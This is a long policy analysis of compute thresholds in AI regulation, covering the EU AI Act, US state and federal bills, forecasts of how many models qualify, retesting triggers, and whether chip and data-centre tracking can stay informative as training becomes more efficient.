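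Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure of risk should trigger only light, reversible duties, while a more accurate measure can justify heavier ones. Compute is crude, but a developer can calculate it before training, so Heim and Koessler would use it to start an examination and seldom to settle the outcome. Some precautions, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, could begin once the model reaches the compute threshold, provided that the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the site in detail only if it does.

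Heim and Koessler think most AI laws should not depend on compute, because a biased hiring tool or a model that infringes copyright does harm whatever its size.

### Two kinds of error

Any threshold will lead a regulator to examine some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, m the harm that an examination would prevent if it is, and c the cost of the examination. Examining the model is worthwhile when

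p × m > c.

Suppose an examination costs $2 million and prevents $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous (both figures are invented). Examining a model is then worthwhile if its chance of being dangerous is more than 1 in 500. If a rule instead imposed duties costing $50 million, the chance would have to exceed 1 in 20. Heavy duties should therefore begin at a higher threshold than light ones, as Heim and Koessler also recommend.

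Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. Suppose that developers release six dangerous models in a year, among many harmless ones.

| Threshold (invented example) | Models examined | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| 10^26 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Raising the threshold saves 30 examinations, or $60 million, but misses two additional dangerous models. That is worthwhile only if each miss costs less than $30 million, far below the harms these laws are meant to prevent. The calculation favours low thresholds as long as crossing them leads to nothing more expensive than an examination.

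Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers, because nobody knows how the chance of danger varies with compute. Legislators have instead set their thresholds based on the largest existing models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described three options. A threshold above the frontier covers only models larger than any yet trained, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A threshold at the frontier also lets a government check what developers say about their best current models. A threshold below the frontier adds a margin of safety but covers many models that will prove harmless.

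### One model under the EU AI Act

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 2.4 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer may learn this before training begins.

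The developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that this particular model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the evidence, the additional duties no longer apply. Otherwise, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Heim and Koessler wanted the code to base particular safeguards on test results rather than on compute alone.

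Suppose a second developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations. It has no duty to notify the Commission, but the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, data, abilities and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A model like the protein designer ESM3, which used about a tenth of the threshold, could come under the rules through designation if it counts as general-purpose. The weakness is that the Commission has to find such models itself.

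The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

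### American laws and bills

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set its general threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the government about models they were training or planning above that level, how they protected the parameters, and what they found when they tried to make the models misbehave. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could find no model officially reported to exceed the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

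The binding American rules therefore come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on developers with revenue above $500 million, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

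The FRONTIER Act would replace these parts of the state laws with federal rules. It has three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks when releasing it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit. To count as large, it must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.
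- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

An earlier draft from June was more lenient towards small companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft applied a revenue test even to the basic category of frontier developer. Under the July text, a company with no revenue has the lowest tier's duties if its model is large enough.

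The bill mostly follows Heim and Koessler's advice, since the tiers lead to reports and inspections. To suspend a model, the Secretary of Commerce would need to find that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless renewed on a new finding. But this power covers only models above the compute threshold, so the Secretary could not suspend a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations even if it turned out to be dangerous. The threshold would therefore limit what the government could do in an emergency, as well as select models for examination.

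Six House members, three from each party, introduced the bill on 23 July. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as H.R. 9925, still in committee. That month, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) cited sources who said the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one, which Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were preparing.

Anthropic (2026) recommended a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic then circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into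 legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

A lower threshold does not make the draft stricter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI that automates AI research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying it would revise the wording that overrides state laws.

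| Rule | Compute threshold | Test of company size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force, with fines possible since August |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biology) | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for main duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
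| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, for the upper two tiers | Introduced, not passed |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion a year | Draft under revision, not introduced |

### How many models qualify

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 40% of it to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for models released in the following two years. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute.

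| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

For the lower threshold, the central forecast means about 37 new models a year on average, with fewer at first and more later.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast from trends in investment and in the number of notable models. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those points would give about 118 at the end of 2028, well within Kumar and Manning's range. But both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

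Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP is the best public one, but it stops in mid-2025. It has 33 models, and Epoch AI rated only nine of those compute estimates as high-precision. Another 22 models probably fell below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra now have published estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Many of the newest models have no published figure, so the public cannot tell whether the forecast of 30 by January 2027 was close. The Commission, which receives the notices, could publish a count without disclosing any developer's compute.

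Even a perfect count of models would differ from the number a regulator must examine. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's rules do not cover models available only outside the EU, such as in China. But companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 was built from V3, but a regulator might well want to test both.

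### Is 10^25 too low?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, opposes Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he said on 30 November that the leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, and that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals.

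The arithmetic is right. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the threshold. A training run of 10^25 operations is also no longer expensive. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour, which many start-ups can raise.

However, few of them would meet Anthropic's other condition. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run is very unlikely to earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion on research. If the bill keeps the framework's test of company size, it would exempt most of the firms that Sacks wants to protect. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, and a size test is one way to do that. The word "eventually" is still partly justified, because AI companies' revenues are growing much faster than prices. Anthropic would adjust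 the revenue figure for inflation, but more companies will pass it each year unless the regulator raises it further.

The objection also assumes that models far apart in training compute are far apart in ability. If training has become three times as efficient each year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 10^25 operations now achieve what would have taken about 6 × 10^26 then. OpenAI's o1 was among the most capable models in the world when it appeared, but if OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, training it took only about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American thresholds of 10^26.

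An older Transformer article, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, argues that thresholds protect small firms, because without one a government that wanted to find dangerous models would have to test them all, and only the largest companies could afford that. But the article assumes that the threshold will slowly rise, so that only a handful of leading developers have to comply. By that standard, Sacks has a fair complaint about a threshold of 10^25 that applies to everyone. Adding a test of company size seems a better remedy than raising the threshold to 10^26 or 10^27, because it spares small firms without exempting a model like o1. However, a small company with an unusually dangerous model would escape examination.

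Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability is weak against a true catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage. Compute counts could still be useful under liability, since the Institute for Law & AI suggests that a court could treat a model's training compute as evidence of whether its developer should have foreseen the harm.

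### Other ways to choose

A regulator could set a threshold that moves with the frontier, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That would make the regulator's staff and budget much easier to plan than under a fixed threshold.

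But a developer cannot tell whether it has crossed a moving threshold unless it knows how much compute its largest competitor used. One-tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10^25, and if that estimate is off by as much as a factor of three, the threshold could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^26. The regulator would have to collect the true figures in confidence and announce the threshold, perhaps every six months. A moving threshold also excludes models that are no safer than those it used to cover. If the largest run grew fivefold in a year, a new model trained with 10^26 operations would no longer qualify, even though better methods would make it more capable than one trained with the same compute the year before.

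A model's tested capability is closer than its training compute to what a regulator cares about. Anthropic's framework suggests adding a capability threshold later, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Using capability as the first filter has two drawbacks. A model must exist before anyone can test it, and testers find it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the result. Cheap automated tests could still work as a second filter for models below the compute threshold. Any that scored close to the leading models would get a full examination.

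The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that this Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The paper takes the idea of systemic risk from finance, where the danger is that one failure spreads through connected institutions, and argues that a compute threshold may overlook small AI systems embedded in important infrastructure. The number of users is a sensible measure for that kind of failure, but a poor one for weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows the number until after release, and a model that a developer uses only internally has no customers.

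*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) adds revenue and particular uses to the list of alternatives, and warns that more efficient designs may make definitions based on operations unsustainable. A developer's total spending on AI avoids part of that problem because it includes the experiments, teacher models and reasoning training that a count of one model's operations can miss. Accountants already know how to audit spending, and the figures are available before a model is finished. But spending identifies companies rather than models, so the regulator would still have to decide which of a company's models to examine.

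The FRONTIER Act applies its spending threshold only to developers that already meet its compute threshold, so a company that spent $20 billion but kept every model below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill. Covering developers that meet either threshold would close this gap, and the compute threshold would then matter mainly for companies below the spending threshold.

### Changing the threshold

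The frontier has moved past the existing thresholds, which have not been amended. In 2024, the American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP were above every known model, and the European threshold of 10^25 was at the frontier. By the end of 2026, the largest known run used about nine times the compute of the American thresholds and 94 times that of the European one. The American thresholds now pick out frontier models, roughly as the European one did when the EU adopted it.

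It is not obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower compute thresholds. Better methods let developers reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. Experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless, which is a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips let more companies afford a given number of operations, so the regulator has more developers to oversee, but they do not change what those operations can produce. Heim and Koessler point out that raising the threshold in response means accepting more risk in exchange for less work. They also suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements in post-training. Reasoning training has since brought a gain of about that size, so a regulator that had followed this advice would already have used up the margin.

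Laws differ in how easily they can be updated. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years, but the official in charge could only raise the threshold. This conflicts with the bill's requirement that the threshold cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better methods into account. If those methods made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them. A bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* is even less flexible, because Congress would have to approve any new definition. Under California's SB 53, a state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them.

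In comments on a draft report for California, LawAI warned that legislators tend to leave out updating mechanisms unless somebody pushes for them, and that a fixed threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. Two years is also a long time between reviews, because the largest training run will grow 25-fold in that time if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Heim and Koessler recommended checking every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. Anthropic proposes a review at least once a year, which seems a reasonable minimum for a formal decision as long as the regulator can designate individual models between reviews.

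### When to test again

Once a model qualifies for testing, someone must decide when to repeat the tests as the developer trains it further or builds a successor. The first company safety policies used compute for this too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase, and Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also limited the time between tests, because fine-tuning can improve a model without using much compute.

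Other triggers have since mostly replaced fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 revision ties testing to new releases and significant changes in ability, and Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold rule. Anthropic now issues regular risk reports. Its framework for legislators would require such a report every six months, and test results for each new release that is materially more capable in a dangerous area or has weaker safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 still lists training compute, but only as one of several possible triggers for lighter tests during development. The others are elapsed time, the stage of development, inference compute and wider access to the model.

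In ordinary conditions, the change makes little practical difference. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a fourfold increase takes

ln 4 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.51 years,

or about six months. The two kinds of rule differ when a new method arrives. Reasoning training made R1-Zero far better at mathematics while adding only about 20% to its training compute. A rule based on a doubling of raw compute would not have called for a new test. A rule based on effective compute should have, but a developer can work out how much a new method has added to effective compute only by testing the model.

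A large increase in compute is still a good reason to test a model before its training run ends, because a developer can schedule those tests in advance and an auditor can check from the logs that they took place. Compute works best as one of several triggers, with the next test due after a fixed increase in compute, a fixed number of months, or a change in training method or tools, whichever comes first.

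## How long compute tracking can stay informative

A government can use compute data as a warning of catastrophe only while dangerous models need large clusters to train, outsiders can find those clusters, and a few companies make nearly all the chips. If one of these conditions fails, the government may still receive accurate figures but learn less from them about danger. The first condition is less secure than the last, because the compute needed for a given capability is falling fast, while chip production is still highly concentrated.

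### Which clusters outsiders can find

Large AI data centres are easy to spot in satellite images because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. One researcher's detection software found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they have the same sort of cooling units as hospitals and offices. They are also more numerous, with perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, compared with perhaps 335 to 1,325 drawing more than 10.

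The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also assumes nobody is trying to hide their clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. A site near the limit of detection could therefore train a model that reaches the American compute thresholds in under a year.

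Sales records cover more of the world's chips than satellite images do. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently counted as H100-equivalents) to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably belong to small firms that nobody has looked into. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million are truly unaccounted for, and they use that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, since a cluster of a million H100s could perform 3.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, nearly four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

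Chip production is the easiest stage to watch, because it still depends on ASML, TSMC and only three makers of high-bandwidth memory. A government that knew where every new chip went would not have to search for data centers, except to find chips sold before the tracking began.

### Four groups of pathways

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strong restrictions, and the paper uses an agreement drafted by MIRI researchers as its plan for restraint. Under the agreement, states would ban training above a compute limit, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that would make the limit ineffective. The paper describes fifteen ways this plan could become impractical and judges whether each could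 be reversed.

| Group | What could go wrong | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | States lose track of existing or new chips, or cannot trust the monitoring | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Training limits | Training spreads over many sites, methods improve, new kinds of AI appear, or research restrictions fail | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, its parameters get out, or it starts to operate on its own | 0 | 0 | 3 |
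| Politics | Society depends on AI, companies resist limits, states refuse inspections, enforcement is weak, or geopolitics changes | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The four reversible pathways are subverted monitoring equipment, company influence, refused inspections and weak enforcement. Governments can replace equipment and change their minds, but they cannot make researchers forget a better training method or be sure they have destroyed every copy of a model.

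Several pathways make others worse. If a state refuses inspections, its rivals find it harder to track its chips. Untracked chips make an agreement less trustworthy, so other states have less reason to accept inspections. Better training methods also matter more when many chips are untracked, because they let a small hidden cluster do more. In Barnett's table of these links, eight of the fifteen pathways could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model.

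Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, but Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. A hidden training run depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, which can grow even if the untracked share stays the same. If 5% of 20 million H100-equivalents were untracked, that would be one million. If the world's stock then grew 2.6-fold in a year and the untracked share stayed at 5%, 2.6 million would be untracked. Barnett suggests steering small buyers towards renting from cloud companies, which would keep chips in large sites while still letting people use them.

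Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so the size of a single site is becoming a less reliable guide to the size of the run. A regulator would have to monitor smaller sites, which is more intrusive, or add up each owner's chips across all its sites.

Barnett's classification is a set of judgements, without probabilities or estimates of how strong each link is. It also measures governments against a demanding plan. Under a law that only requires honest companies to report large training runs, governments do not need to find every hidden chip, and Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring is less relevant to such rules.

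The definition of a dangerous model is also broad, because it includes models that could substantially help develop a directly harmful one. METR's finding that AI help accounted for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that some models may already be close to meeting that definition. If so, part of the window in which compute tracking is informative has nearly closed.

Barnett argues that nobody will recognise a point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. This is a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden, but it is weaker for burdensome ones because the same argument could be made at any date and for any precaution, however burdensome.

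### How fast the compute requirement falls

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor r stays constant, the time for the requirement to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = ln(C₀ ÷ C₁) ÷ ln r.

For a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, the time until it needs only 10^23 is

ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years at the low rate, and

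ln 1,000 ÷ ln 60 ≈ 1.7 years at the high rate.

The table adds a middle rate and the number of H100s needed to finish the training in 100 days, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic.

| Compute needed | H100s for 100 days | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | Now | Now | Now |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 10^24 | 290 | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
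| 10^23 | 29 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

The first tenfold fall takes the cluster well below the size that satellites can reliably find. The chips in the last row would fit in four ordinary servers. Newer chips would reduce the numbers further.

The range is wide partly because the two ends measure different things. The threefold figure comes from a study of pre-training alone, using models from 2012 to 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a similar range of two- to sixfold. The 60-fold figure, which MIRI published in December 2025, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It also measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that another developer already has. They can learn from the leader's published methods or train on its outputs, neither of which helps a developer trying to reach a new capability first.

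The data are also thin. MIRI fitted a line for each of several ability levels, using only models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and there were often just five or six of these. The resulting rates ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Their weighted average was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60, but the median was 16-fold.

The high result depends little on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the wasteful models a forum critic had blamed for it. Without them, MIRI's average dropped only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's forecast for the following year implied that the compute needed to reach one level of ability would fall about 13-fold, which the post's author also thought likely. Their expectations were much closer than the headline number suggests.

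Other methods have the same problem. When Ho and colleagues compared individual models directly, their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and they called the method quite unreliable. Anson Ho, the study's first author, writes in a personal piece for Epoch AI's newsletter that one of Ho's papers wrongly assumed every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this might reduce the paper's growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Ho's own best guess for all training is also tenfold a year, so the middle column seems the most reasonable one to plan with, as long as nobody relies on it heavily.

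A constant rate assumes that improvements help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is untrue of the most important improvements. They suggest that much of the measured progress may have come from growing compute budgets, with fewer new inventions than the estimates imply. If so, progress could slow when compute stops growing, and the last steps down to 10^23 could take longer than the table shows.

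The calculation also assumes that research continues at its present pace and that the compute needed for each ability falls at the same rate. Automated research could speed this decline, while restrictions on research could slow it. So far, the compute needed has fallen more slowly for abilities that depend on broad knowledge than for mathematical skill. A government worried about a particular danger would do better to measure how much compute the relevant ability needs than to apply an average. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for an international compute limit, which would be lowered when a model matched an earlier one on a broad set of tests with less compute.

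### After somebody has trained the model

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one copy takes only a few. Before the model exists, a government can reasonably focus on the handful of organisations with enough chips to train it. Once its parameters are available to others, anyone with a small cluster can run it, so a list of large clusters no longer shows who can run the model.

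The parameters are also easy to copy. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Training creates many copies, because developers spread the parameters over many chips and save versions along the way. A developer that deleted a dangerous model would have no accepted way to prove it to another state.

The number of chips would still limit how many copies of a model an operator could run and how much compute each copy could use per task. This limit offers little reassurance about harms that one copy could help cause, such as the design of a biological weapon.

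Another problem is that models that can do AI research could improve training methods without a large training run, and that work would not show up in training compute totals.

### What international tracking would add

A government can compel reports from companies on its own territory but has to estimate what happens elsewhere. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to fill this gap. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The AI agency would set safety standards, check that companies and states followed them, and help more countries benefit from advanced AI.

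Belfield would build the agency in five stages: governments test leading models, their AI safety institutes share methods and results, international summits agree on standards, the agency begins to monitor compliance, and finally it tries out audits and inspections of data centres. This could take a long time. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but states did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s.

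A second treaty would give states a reason to take part. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions on nuclear exports. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not simply stockpile them and leave the agreement.

The agreement would begin with a registry that gave each advanced chip an identity number and recorded every change of owner. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. The registry would cover only about one in 400,000 of the chips made worldwide. It may be the most useful part of the proposal for judging risk, because subtracting the chips found in declared data centres from the number produced would show how many were missing, even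 if nobody knew where they were.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check such declarations. Scher also wrote MIRI's 60-fold estimate, and much of the work on verification comes from people who want strict limits on AI. In the simplest method, which needs no new technology, each country declares its AI data centres, inspectors count a random sample of the chips, and cameras show whether any leave. Inspectors would need fewer visits if chips securely reported their own location, but Scher and Thiergart expected such chips to take at least two years to develop.

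The location of chips does not show how they are used. One way to check their use is for a data centre to record every job it runs. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the jobs to confirm the records, and the operator would show that the chip-hours not covered by the records were too few for a prohibited training run.

Ruling out a training run above a compute limit gets harder as the limit falls. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million of them at 40% utilisation. Inspectors can rule out such a run by verifying about 21% of the site's chip-hours, because the rest would be too few to complete it. They would need to verify 92% to rule out a run of 10^25 operations, and more than 99% for 10^24.

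Many treaty proposals nevertheless set low limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals to regulate models above thresholds as low as 10^21 operations, and the MIRI draft that Barnett uses would ban training above 10^24. About 290 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 100 days, and that is far too few chips for satellites to find. The draft therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory, and it would require monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

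Monitoring built into the chips could reduce the number of inspectors needed, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least developed. Chips that count their own operations might take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If methods improve threefold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 2 × 10^23 after five and a half years. If they improve tenfold each year, it would need fewer than 10^21.

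### Objections and replies

Companies have good reason to keep inspectors out of their data centres, which hold their most valuable secrets. In the 1990s, the American drug industry similarly objected that inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention would expose its secrets. Belfield replies that inspectors could visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks for tampering, without looking at what the chips were computing. This answers the objection well for counting chips, but less well for verifying their work, because re-running a job can expose code and data. Both sides would therefore need a data centre they trusted, and Scher and Thiergart warn that building one could take years of collaboration.

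Compute at military sites is even harder to track. A state is unlikely to open these sites to a rival, and even a state with no secret AI programme would have trouble proving that it has none. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but concedes that leaders probably would not accept such inspections of AI sites today. Earlier arms agreements, in the 1970s, relied on satellites and other intelligence because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its soil. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities. This would help, but armed forces that rely on AI may not agree to it.

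A tracking system could also give too much power to whoever runs it. If chips needed regular permission to keep working, the authority that issued it could shut down another country's AI. Some designers would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has worked out in detail how this would work. A system meant only to inform governments can avoid this problem by having no shut-off switch. It would still favour large cloud companies if it led to more chips being housed in their data centres. Small organisations could still own chips housed there, but they would depend on the cloud company to keep the chips running.

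Countries outside the group might see the scheme as another way of dividing states into those allowed to have a powerful technology and those that are not, a common complaint about the NPT. Belfield answers that American export controls already exclude some countries, and that an agreement would at least give them a way to regain access. But Belfield also thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely. Such an agency would be much less useful for judging risk, because it would add the least information about China, where outside estimates are weakest.

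The last objection is that governments would spend years building a system to track compute, which may stop being informative before the system is finished. Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if methods improved significantly or if training no longer needed large sites. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) partly answers this objection by describing how better methods let more people reach an existing capability but also let those with the most compute reach new ones first.

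Large clusters could therefore remain the best place to look for new dangerous capabilities, even after older ones become cheap to reproduce. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute and a fixed compute budget would match the leader's present capability in 4.2 years if compute efficiency improved threefold a year, or in 1.1 years if it improved 60-fold. A government that watched the leaders would have that long to prepare defences, or less if somebody stole or released the model.

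This reply supports the cheaper parts of the system better than the expensive ones. A chip registry and basic inspections need no new technology, and they would be useful even if compute data stayed informative for only a few years. The case for chips with built-in monitoring depends on methods improving slowly, or on governments agreeing to slow that improvement.
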